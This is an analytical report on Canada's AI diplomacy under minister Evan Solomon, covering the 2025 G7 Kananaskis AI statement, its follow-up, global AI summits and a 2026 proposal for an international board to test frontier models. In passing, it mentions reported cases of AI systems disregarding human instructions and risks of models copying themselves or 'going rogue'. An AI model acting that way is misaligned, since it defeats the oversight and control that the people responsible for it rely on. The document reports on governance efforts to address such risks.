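# Evan Solomon's AI diplomacy: Canada's 2025 G7 presidency and the international summits that followed

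## Solomon's appointment and the state of AI diplomacy in mid-2025

Evan Solomon, a Canadian politician and former broadcaster, became Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence on 13 May 2025. Canada held the G7 presidency that year, and about five weeks after Solomon took office, Prime Minister Mark Carney hosted the group's leaders at Kananaskis, Alberta. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Carney's government used the presidency to promote AI adoption, meaning the use of existing AI tools by businesses and governments. In 2026 it campaigned for an international board that would test AI models before release. When Solomon took office, governments had already been negotiating about AI for seven years, first in the G7 and later also at a separate series of global summits.

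### Solomon's office and first speech

Before entering politics, Solomon spent more than two decades in broadcasting and hosted political programmes on CBC and CTV, according to his official biography, the Government of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025). He was later publisher of GZERO Media, a world-affairs news outlet, and a senior executive at its parent, the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. He won Toronto Centre for the Liberals on 28 April 2025, in his first election, and joined the cabinet fifteen days later.

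Solomon's job was new. Until then, the industry minister had largely handled AI, the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM noted on the day of the appointment. Carney gave industry to Mélanie Joly and AI to Solomon, along with a campaign promise to spend $2.5 billion on broadband and data centres, according to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*. Solomon did not get his own department. The cabinet first designated Industry and Canadian Heritage to support him (Justice Canada, *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage*, 2025), then cut the list to Industry alone on 3 July (Canada Gazette, *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister*, 2025).

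Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, six days before the G7 leaders met, at an event in Ottawa organised by the think tank Canada 2020. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* lists four priorities: scaling up the Canadian AI industry, driving adoption, ensuring that Canadians trust the technology, and ensuring that they have sovereignty over it. In a distinction that soon mattered at the G7, Solomon said big companies were already leading on AI use, while small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were not and needed government encouragement.

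Much of the rest was industrial policy. Solomon wanted the government to "champion our champions", above all Cohere, a Toronto company that sells generative AI tools. In *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*, Hemmadi (2025) reported that Solomon spoke of investing billions of dollars and of government contracts that would help startups attract foreign investors. He also suggested that the tax agency or the immigration department could use chatbots to answer clients' questions.

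Solomon still planned some regulation, which would focus on privacy and data protection and which the government would build in steps. He said he would not try to saddle the "bucking bronco called AI innovation", but he wanted to make sure "the horse doesn't kick people in the face". He also said the previous government's AI bill, which lapsed in January 2025, was "not gone", though he would have to re-examine it. Hemmadi took this to mean that Solomon was in no hurry to revive the bill, and added that he had ruled out a new large-scale consultation.

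Solomon based his case for caution mostly on how other countries behaved. In a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, he said that neither the Americans nor the Chinese wanted to accept "any constraint or regulation", that international constraints had suffered "lots of leakages", and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. This is a decent argument against rules that only Canada would have, but it works against rules shared by many countries only if Washington and Beijing really would refuse them. In June 2025, Washington at least seemed very likely to refuse, since Congress was considering a bill that could stop American states from regulating AI for a decade.

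### How the G7 works

The G7 has no charter, legal existence or permanent staff. Its presidency passes from one member to the next each January. Italy held it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the country holding the presidency hosts the annual leaders' summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, pays for the group's work and decides which outside countries to invite. It also sets the agenda, which is the duty that matters most for AI.

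The leaders meet for only two or three days, so most of the drafting happens beforehand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* explains that ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, negotiate the policy in earlier meetings. Ministers also meet separately by subject and issue their own texts. For 2026, France planned seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups. Carney was responsible for the leaders' summit, while Solomon's natural place was among the industry, digital and technology ministers, who met in Montréal that December.

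The G7 has no charter and therefore no voting procedure. Every leader must accept a text issued in the leaders' names, so any one of them can block it. At Kananaskis the leaders could not agree on a joint declaration on Ukraine, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 summit ended with the traditional comprehensive communiqué. When the leaders cannot agree on everything, they usually issue separate statements on the subjects where all seven do. A host with ambitions on AI can therefore take the wording only as far as the most reluctant member will allow.

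Signing also does not create a legal duty. G7 decisions are "not legally binding", according to the German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven*, but they carry political weight because the members are rich and other countries watch what they decide. If a government ignores what its leader signed, the others can do little more than complain.

### What earlier G7 summits had promised on AI

Canada had some claim to AI as a G7 topic. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, counts each separate promise on AI in the summit texts and finds none before 2018, when Canada hosted the leaders at Charlevoix, Quebec. The group also scores how fully members kept a few selected promises from each summit.

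| Summit | AI commitments | Compliance with the one commitment scored |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | 100% |
| United States 2020 | 0 | – |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | 94% |
| Elmau 2022 | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | none scored |

Kirton classes 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments as dealing with the risks of AI. The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists twelve points, which Kirton splits into 23 commitments (the 24th comes from elsewhere in the summit's texts). Many of them concern privacy, security or bias, but the leaders also promised to promote "commercial adoption of AI", encourage its use by SMEs, support training in science and engineering, and keep markets open. Around ten of the 23 read more like economic, labour or equality policy than risk management, so the count of 21 holds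 only if "risk" includes the risk that some people miss out on the benefits. Charlevoix was more cautious in tone than what Canada produced in 2025, but AI adoption by small companies was among the G7's AI commitments from the start.

The number of commitments is also a poor guide to their importance. The Hiroshima summit produced only six, but one instructed ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which became the G7's most substantial work on AI. The Apulia summit produced a varied set of 25. G7 leaders there promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes, an action plan on AI in the workplace, a "brand" to identify organisations that follow the Hiroshima code, and cooperation on spreading AI among micro, small and medium-sized enterprises. Canada took up this last issue a year later.

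Kirton puts average compliance with G7 AI commitments at 92%, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The 92% is based on four commitments, three of which were promises to keep talking: to go on exploring ways to share AI research, to rally partners ahead of an AI meeting in Paris, and to start the Hiroshima discussions. Only the Charlevoix commitment, on retraining workers, called for programmes at home, and it got the lowest score of the four. Four cases can't settle much, but they hardly support Kirton's conclusion.

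### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, when chatbots and other generative AI had suddenly become a concern for heads of government. The Hiroshima AI Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, which G7 leaders welcomed in a joint statement later that year (G7, 2023). The digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December 2023. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa call it the first package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

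The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced systems. Under the first and most important, a developer should test a system at several stages, particularly before putting it on the market, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. Risks to test for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattack capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. After release, the developer should watch for misuse and publish a report on each significant new system's capabilities and limits. It should also share information about incidents with governments and competitors, and protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Other actions cover watermarks for AI-generated content,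 safety research, technical standards and the protection of personal data.

The entire code is voluntary. It was meant for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance", and different jurisdictions could implement it in their own ways. G7 policy since 2023 had therefore been to ask companies to test their systems before release, an idea that Carney and Solomon took up in 2026.

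The G7 turned to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, to find out whether anyone was honouring the request. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened on 7 February 2025, four months before Kananaskis. It is a questionnaire built around the eleven actions. An organisation describes how it identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers so that outsiders can compare them. The answers are self-reported, and according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The French Foreign Ministry therefore overstates the framework's role when it describes it as a mechanism to "certify" those who apply the code successfully.

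Take-up has been modest. The OECD initially published reports from 19 organisations, and the first round came to 25. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a running tally by an AI policy research centre, still showed 25 in May 2026, more than a year after the launch. Governments were much keener, with 66 countries and regions in the Hiroshima "Friends Group" by March 2026, but joining the group requires much less of a government than the questionnaire requires of a company. The OECD has since opened a second version of the framework to organisations that only provide or deploy AI systems, which may raise the number of reports without revealing more about the most capable models.

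### The global AI summits

Alongside the G7, a second track of AI diplomacy began in November 2023, when the British government invited other governments, including China's, and AI companies to Bletchley Park. The Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported that 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreeing to share information about it.

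The next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, brought the most concrete results of the series so far. The UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes* announced that ten countries and the EU would link their publicly funded institutes, which study and test AI models. Canada and every other G7 member signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, but China did not. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, treats companies' promises as the summit's main achievement. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI all promised to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to tolerable levels. These promises were also voluntary. When Solomon said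 a year later that constraints had not worked internationally, the G7 and these summits had produced little besides requests and pledges.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the focus had moved away from safety. The organisers replaced "safety" in the title with "action", France announced €109 billion of AI investment, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement. Observers agree on the direction of the shift but differ slightly on when it began. Anda Bologa's *AI Summitry*, published by CEPA, dates it to Seoul, where the talks widened from the leading laboratories to the use of AI across the economy. A participant in all four summits, speaking on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, dates it to Paris and links it to a growing reluctance in Europe to be known only as a regulator. Paris seems more likely, because the companies' safety pledges and the network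 of safety institutes both date from Seoul. In New Delhi in February 2026, some 91 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

The meetings also grew, from about 100 participants at Bletchley Park to over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). They object that governance and safety have given way to innovation and the promotion of national AI champions. Solomon's Ottawa speech four months after Paris, in which he spoke of championing champions, fits their description well.

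The summits changed focus so quickly partly because of how they are organised. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series still runs on informal arrangements and a makeshift secretariat, and that each host drives the agenda. A British government worried about catastrophe could make safety the subject in 2023, and a French government looking for investment could change it in 2025. Carney had much the same freedom as host of the G7 that June, if the other six leaders would sign the result.

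## The Kananaskis statement on AI and what the G7 delivered by December 2025

The G7 leaders, including the United States, issued the *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025) on 17 June 2025, the last day of the Kananaskis summit, with an annex called the AI Adoption Roadmap. At about 1,800 words, it was by far the longest of the six joint statements listed in the Canadian Prime Minister's closing summary. Hemmadi (2025), in *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab*, found it "far lighter on regulatory talk" than earlier G7 communiqués and noted that the summit had started no major new work on AI rules.

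### The four commitments

The leaders made commitments on public services, SMEs, energy and developing countries. They were most specific about public services, where Canada took on much of the work. Canada would run the GovAI Grand Challenge, a competition for AI tools that governments could use, and host "Rapid Solution Labs" to address obstacles to adoption. A new G7 AI Network (GAIN), made up of government AI experts, would support the competition, write a roadmap for scaling up successful projects, and create a catalogue of open-source and shareable tools. The leaders also told ministers to explore "strategic investments" in public-sector AI, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

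The main promise to SMEs was the Roadmap. The leaders also said they would prepare workers for the changes AI brings, partly through a voluntary compendium of best practices, and would encourage girls and people from communities "left behind by globalization" to study science and engineering.

On energy, the leaders acknowledged that more AI would put growing pressure on power grids. They promised to cooperate on more efficient models and data centres and to use AI in energy research. They also told ministers to deliver a workplan on AI and energy before the end of the year, which was the only promise in the text with a deadline.

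The commitment to developing countries was the vaguest. The leaders offered to share expertise, invest in local projects and work with local universities, voluntarily and on "mutually agreed terms". They planned to do this through named initiatives, such as Germany's FAIR Forward, which teaches AI skills, and an Italian-led AI hub for African companies. They did not specify funding for this or any other commitment.

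### The AI Adoption Roadmap

The Roadmap has four parts. Under "readiness and competitiveness", the leaders said they would promote programmes that give small companies access to computing power, expert help and trained staff, and that publicise successful uses of AI. They also planned to prepare an AI Adoption Blueprint with the OECD, containing policy recommendations for governments and case studies for businesses. Talent exchanges would connect students and researchers who know AI with companies that need them.

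The last part, on trust, was the only one to build on the Hiroshima AI Process. In it the leaders promised three things:

- to work with SMEs, AI developers and standards bodies on the problems of deploying AI
- to publish a toolkit for organisations that deploy it
- to raise awareness of the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code

The Roadmap annexed to the statement is worded more cautiously than the statement itself. The leaders "commit to" publishing a blueprint in the statement, but in the Roadmap they "intend to deliver" one, with recommendations that governments "can choose to implement". On talent exchanges, they "expect to encourage a focus" on matching AI skills to particular industries, a promise so loosely worded that any government would find it hard to break.

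Kirton counts 47 AI commitments in the statement and its annex, nearly twice as many as at any earlier summit. They make up 36% of the 130 commitments in the summit's joint statements, or just under a third of the 148 when the chair's summary is included. These figures exaggerate the size of the programme because Kirton counts almost every sentence and bullet point separately, and the annex repeats much of the main text. As a result, four of the 47 commitments concern the Blueprint and another six concern the talent exchanges.

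### The missing safety language

The risks the leaders mentioned were strain on power grids, disruption to jobs, privacy, human rights, intellectual property, and the danger that poorer countries would miss out. They did not mention AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, or losing control of a system, and they promised no testing of frontier models. By Kirton's count, eight of the 47 commitments recognise a risk, compared with 21 of 24 at Charlevoix. That count is generous, because about half of the eight do little more than put a phrase like "responsible" or "trusted and secure" in front of "AI".

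The Kananaskis statement never uses the word "safety". It uses "safe" once, in the title of a 2024 G7 action plan on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" at work. The Hiroshima process had used the same three adjectives, but the Kananaskis statement changed them to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". This looks like a deliberate choice by negotiators who had the older wording in front of them.

*G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (Haeck, Djuric and Verhelst, 2025), a POLITICO report based on a draft of the statement, called the draft "a break with the past" and pointed out that it mentioned the Hiroshima code only once. The final version also mentioned the code only once, although it referred to the wider Hiroshima process five times. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) objected that the leaders had mostly neglected the possibility that AI could malfunction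 or be used to do harm. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, RAND Europe analysts Shamir and Khullar (2025) listed what the leaders could have agreed instead: joint research on evaluating models, coordinated disclosure by AI companies, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and common export controls. They argued that none of these would have required a member to give up its competitive advantage, though export controls seem a doubtful example.

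The critics were right about frontier models. A quarter of the Roadmap was about trust, but that section was written for small companies that buy AI tools and want to reassure their customers. It put no new demands on the companies that build the most capable models, and the only thing the leaders offered those developers on the Hiroshima code was to publicise its questionnaire. The statement can still reasonably be defended, since the G7 did not withdraw the code and safety work continued elsewhere. Shamir and Khullar themselves noted that Canada and the United Kingdom agreed at the time of the summit on a partnership between their AI safety institutes.

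It is less clear who caused the shift. Kraus attributes much of it to the Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation, and suggests that other leaders may have stayed off the subject to avoid conflict. He also shows that France had turned against strict rules in late 2023, well before Trump returned to office, as its own AI industry grew. Canada also seems to have needed little pressure, since Solomon had announced the same change of emphasis in Ottawa a week before the leaders signed.

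### Solomon's part

Solomon probably had little influence on the wording. He had been a minister for five weeks, Carney was the host, and Hemmadi describes the summit's declarations as pre-negotiated. The ministers' meeting also came after the leaders' summit because of Canada's spring election, Paul Samson, head of the think tank CIGI, said in a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME. Solomon therefore spent the rest of the year following up on promises the leaders had already made.

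Even then, Solomon's colleagues did much of the work. Shafqat Ali, the president of the Treasury Board, launched the Grand Challenge on 17 November. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's news release, *Launch of the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* (2025), quotes Solomon. Energy ministers handled the energy workplan. Solomon contributed mainly on SMEs, through the meeting of industry, digital and technology ministers that he and Mélanie Joly hosted in Montréal on 8 and 9 December.

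Reporters there asked Solomon about the split between Europe and the United States over regulation, the same day he announced new agreements with Germany and the EU. According to CJME, he said he was "delighted" that the Americans were taking part, that Canada and Europe both wanted to balance privacy and safety with innovation, and that "every country is going to chart its own path". The ministers' joint text, the G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2025), does not contain the word "safety" either, but it endorses "sector-specific and risk-based approaches" to increase trust in AI.

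### What was ready in Montréal

By the end of the Montréal meeting, the G7 had delivered the energy workplan and the products it had promised for businesses, but it had not finished two of the tools for governments.

| Promise | Position on 9 December 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SME AI Adoption Blueprint | Delivered | Canada launched it at the meeting |
| Toolkit for deployers | Delivered | Published for the meeting |
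| G7 AI Network | Delivered | Canada convened and chaired it |
| Rapid Solution Labs | Delivered | Ran from 17 November to 1 December |
| Energy and AI workplan | Delivered | Energy ministers issued it on 31 October |
| Catalogue of shared tools | Unfinished | A directory of links followed in March 2026 |
| Roadmap for scaling government projects | Unfinished | Canada published it on 30 March 2026 |
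| Talent exchanges | Unfinished | Canada planned a call for proposals in 2026 |

Solomon singled out the Blueprint and the toolkit as work "that Canada took the lead on", in a closing statement quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025). This is accurate, since the meeting's official page, from Canada's industry department ISED, lists both among the resources that the Canadian presidency prepared. The other ministers joined a separate statement about the Blueprint, which conceded that the available infrastructure "does not always meet SMEs' access and affordability needs", as the payments news site PYMNTS reported. They recommended more broadband in underserved areas, more investment in computing and cloud services, better access to industry data, and open-source or open-weight models (which companies can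 download and run themselves) as a cheaper way to experiment.

The Rapid Solution Labs turned out to be a single two-week online competition with four problems, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge*. Teams from the G7 countries and the EU submitted more than 100 proposals. In March 2026 the judges chose seven, including tools for filling in government forms, cutting hospital paperwork and monitoring the condition of infrastructure. Each could receive up to $10,000 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding*, 2026), so the awards came to at most $70,000 of the $100,000 available, which is very little for a programme meant to show governments how to use AI. The Institute for Advanced Study (2025) had already complained in August 2025 that there was too little evidence that governments were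 prioritising AI in education, housing and healthcare, as they had promised, while military and security uses took a disproportionate share.

Both unfinished tools appeared about three months after Canada's presidency ended. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026) is a long checklist for officials, covering everything from defining a problem to retiring a system, with some useful questions, such as whether another department already has a tool that would do the job. The catalogue became the Government of Canada's *G7 AI Solution Directory*, a page of links to catalogues that members run themselves. Canada's entry was an early version of its AI register, France's catalogue was still under development, and there was no American or Japanese one. An official looking for a tool to reuse would have to search each catalogue separately,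 in English, French or German.

The G7 energy ministers finished their work two months before the deadline. The *Energy and AI Work Plan* (2025) covers power supply for data centres, the use of AI to run electricity grids, and protection of both against cyberattacks and infiltration. It also encourages companies to measure and report the energy their models use, but only through voluntary schemes. It has no budget, targets or dates. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it.

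The promise to sustain investment in SMEs is harder to check, because the programme lists that members shared in Montréal don't show what the promise changed. The lists, reproduced in ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, cover "existing and planned" programmes. Canada listed $174 million over three years for adoption and commercialisation, plus $925.6 million from its 2025 budget for computing capacity and AI in the public service, of which $800 million came from funds it had already set aside. The EU's largest item, €200 billion, combines public and private money. Britain's list begins with a plan from January 2025, five months before Kananaskis, and Germany's includes everything spent under its national AI strategy since 2018.

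The talent exchanges had barely started. ISED describes a plan for Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that places researchers with companies, to invite proposals in 2026 and "gauge the level of interest". Kirton had expected the ministers to act on the leaders' instruction to explore strategic investments in public-sector AI, but the Montréal declaration mentions neither those investments nor the promised compendium of best practices for the workplace. On the Hiroshima code, the ministers noted "interest in its continued uptake" and asked the OECD to help readers understand the companies' reports.

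### Compliance scores

The G7 Research Group, which Kirton directs, tracked what each member did after Kananaskis. Its analysts picked 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and searched public sources for relevant action between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. A member scored +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group then converted the averages into percentages, so that +1 became 100% and 0 became 50%. Three of the 20 commitments came from the AI statement, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give these results:

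| Member | Closing digital divides | Investing in AI adoption by SMEs | Using AI in energy systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Germany | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| United States | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | 94% | 88% | 88% |

Compliance with the three AI commitments averages 90%, against 80% for all 20 commitments. Some of that compliance came late. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which covers the period up to 28 December 2025, gives the SME commitment only 75%, because France and Germany had not yet earned full marks. The G7 Research Group has also published a figure of 91%, which includes the summit's quantum commitments.

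The SME scores are consistent with the members' own accounts, since Japan and the United States, the two that got only partial credit, are also the only two whose entries in ISED's list never mention SMEs. But the scored commitments were easy to meet. A government can "sustain investments" by continuing what it was already doing, and almost any aid project with a digital component helps to close digital divides. The analysts did not score the Blueprint, the toolkit, the catalogue or the energy workplan, although it is much easier to check whether the G7 delivered those.

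## From the New Delhi summit to the proposed technology stability board

Solomon began 2026 promoting Canadian AI abroad in much the same terms as in Montréal. By December he was telling reporters that the world urgently needed a body to oversee the safety of AI models. The proposal for that body, a technology stability board, dates from September, although Carney had been comparing AI to the 2008 banking crisis since June.

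### The New Delhi summit

The India AI Impact Summit in February was the fourth of the global summits that began at Bletchley Park. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to Republic of India* (2026) reads mostly like the record of a trade mission. Solomon met Indian officials and technology executives, helped host a reception for more than 150 Indian and Canadian leaders, and watched the University of Waterloo sign agreements with Tata Consultancy Services and upGrad, two Indian companies. With ministers from India and Australia, he reaffirmed a three-way technology partnership announced at the G20 the previous November.

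Solomon also joined working sessions on AI safety, inclusion and responsible governance. On the last day he addressed the council of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group that Canada and France launched in 2020. The government did not report what he argued in any of these sessions. In the statement it quoted, Solomon talked about investment, growth and jobs, and mentioned AI that "people can trust" only at the end.

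The Canadian release mentions neither the summit's working group on science nor the New Delhi Declaration, so it does not show whether Canada endorsed the declaration. The answer matters little because the declaration is not legally binding on any government.

At the reception, Solomon repeated that Canada intended to work with LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to develop AI that is safe by design. Bengio, who won the Turing Award for helping to develop modern AI, was present.

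### Carney's comparison with 2008

Under France's presidency, the G7 held a digital ministers' meeting in Paris and a leaders' summit in June 2026. Days before the leaders met, an American export ban forced the AI company Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Carney told reporters in Ireland that the shutdown showed the danger of depending on a small number of powerful models, and compared that dependence to the links between banks in 2008, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

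The comparison is good but limited. Banks in 2008 had lent to and insured each other so heavily that one failure threatened the rest. Similarly, if thousands of companies run their software and customer service on the same model, they can all lose it on the same day. But Carney was talking about losing access to a useful product. A government order had taken these models away, and testing them before release would not have prevented that. The September proposal came from a different worry, that models might themselves do serious harm, and addressing it probably requires different powers.

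### The September proposal

In mid-September, Carney spoke in favour of a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Solomon raised AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September. Four days later, he discussed the proposed body with his G7 counterparts and said it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

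The most likely trigger for the proposal was the public alarm about AI in those weeks. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026), published on 17 September, describes a "heated global debate" that had begun in the previous week. The news agency attributed the alarm to warnings about AI's risks to humans and to documented cases of AI systems disregarding human instructions. The timing fits, though Carney's remarks in June suggest that he already had the financial crisis in mind and that the alarm in September was an occasion to make the proposal.

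Solomon's new position is partly consistent with his earlier one. In June 2025 he objected mainly to Canada regulating alone while the United States and China refused any constraint, and an international board would answer that objection if both countries joined. But he also said that international constraints did not fully work, and the board would have to overcome that problem.

On the day Solomon spoke to the G7, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly calling for stronger oversight of AI. The United States was still rejecting any push to regulate it, as The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported. As the G7's most powerful member, the United States could block the idea Solomon was asking the group to support.

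### Testing the financial analogy

Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, first as governor of the Bank of Canada and then as governor of the Bank of England. The G20 created the board in 2009, after the banking crisis, to get national financial authorities to act together. It now covers authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and groups of regulators, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). As that title shows, the board had taken up frontier AI by the end of August, about two weeks before Carney suggested a new board modelled on it.

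The Financial Stability Board has very little power of its own. It can agree on a standard, press its members to adopt it, and publish each member's progress, but it cannot fine banks, inspect their books or close them. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and its members decide by consensus.

The Financial Stability Board's agreements can still lead to binding rules. In 2015, under Carney, the board agreed that the world's largest banks should hold enough capital and special debt to absorb their own losses if they failed, so that taxpayers would not have to rescue them. National regulators then wrote the standard into their own rules, which they could do because every member already had officials with legal authority over its banks.

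Few governments have comparable authority over AI developers, and this is where the analogy runs into trouble.

| Task | How it works for banks | What testing AI models before release would need |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Members agree them by consensus | Agreement on which tests to run and what counts as failing |
| Getting inside the company | National supervisors examine banks under national law | A legal right to test unreleased models, or the developer's consent |
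| Acting on a bad result | National supervisors can restrict or close a bank | A power to delay or stop a release |
| Checking on members | Members review each other and publish the results | Much the same |

A board modeled on the Financial Stability Board could do the first and last of these tasks. For the other two, it would need domestic laws in member countries or a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can inspect nuclear facilities because governments have signed agreements that let its inspectors in. The remaining option, relying on developers' consent, would be the quickest way to start. Some developers already let government institutes test their models, but a company that expected a bad result could refuse.

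Speed is another difficulty. The 2015 standard for banks first applied in 2019, which is tolerable for institutions that change slowly. AI companies release new frontier models every few months, so a board that took four years to agree on a test would be testing for the wrong things.

A technology board's access to AI models would also depend on which governments joined. The United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board, and most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Without those two governments, a technology board could still share findings about models after their release, but it would have trouble getting access to the important ones beforehand.

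Solomon's descriptions of the board have varied. In September he said that the board itself would evaluate models. On 10 November, at a press conference in Vancouver, he called it an "international cooperative mechanism" that would let countries "get together on model testing, evaluation, incident reporting, and model release" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). This version is much closer to the Financial Stability Board. It would be far easier to set up, because governments could begin by sharing test methods and accident reports without giving anyone the power to stop a release. Solomon may have been speaking loosely on one of the two occasions, but neither description makes clear whether the board could hold up a release, which is the most important question about it.

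### Canada's own safety work

On 23 September, reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the effort to set up the board. According to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026), he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", then pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for AI chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI, which he called a "very leading" role. The answer is strange, since his own prime minister had been raising the board with other leaders, but it does show where Canada could act on its own.

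In Vancouver, Solomon said he had tabled domestic legislation that would give people a right to have data deleted and AI deepfakes taken down, and would stop "surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price. He also promised a digital regulator with "teeth to hold big tech accountable". These measures would mostly protect consumers and privacy. They would not address whether a frontier model was safe to release, which Solomon treated as a separate problem requiring both a domestic and an international response.

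The $150 million goes to that separate problem. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own, and that could act as a check on AI agents that do. Bengio argues that its design would make it incapable of "going rogue". The Canadian Press reported that Canada is paying the whole $150 million, while Jäger reported that Canada and Germany are paying it together. The first account seems more likely because it paraphrases Solomon's own answer, whereas the second is the reporter's background note.

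The Canadian AI Safety Institute has received less money. It opened in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, and Solomon said in Vancouver that the government had invested "another $50 million". He listed its work as model testing, evaluation, release and incident reporting, almost exactly the list he gave for the international board. Canada therefore has a small national version of the board it is proposing, though it set up the institute to do research, not to regulate.

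According to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, Solomon said in April 2026 that the AI safety institute had gained access to all the "protocols" of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that it was working on a report, and that "we will get accountability". Reading a company's protocols, or procedures, can show what it intends to do when something goes wrong, but it does not replace testing the model.

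The institute's main foreign partner is Britain's AI Security Institute. The two agreed on their partnership in June 2025, and a month later the Canadian institute joined the Alignment Project, a British-led fund of £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, and Solomon cited it in Vancouver as part of Canada's response to AI that "goes rogue". The partnership doesn't give either institute a right to see unreleased models, but it is the most practical part of the international work so far because both institutes already run tests and can compare methods without waiting for the G7 to agree.

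### The Paris Call and the November summits

Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with France, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to have AI models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A safety group criticized the call as weak (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The text supports that criticism because it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

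The critics have the stronger argument. "Where appropriate" lets each signer decide when outside testing is needed, and the Hiroshima code had already asked developers for both outside testing and incident reporting in 2023. Some companies signed the Paris Call directly alongside governments, which may make it more awkward for them to hide an incident. But fewer governments support it than support the Hiroshima code, and it asks for little that is new.

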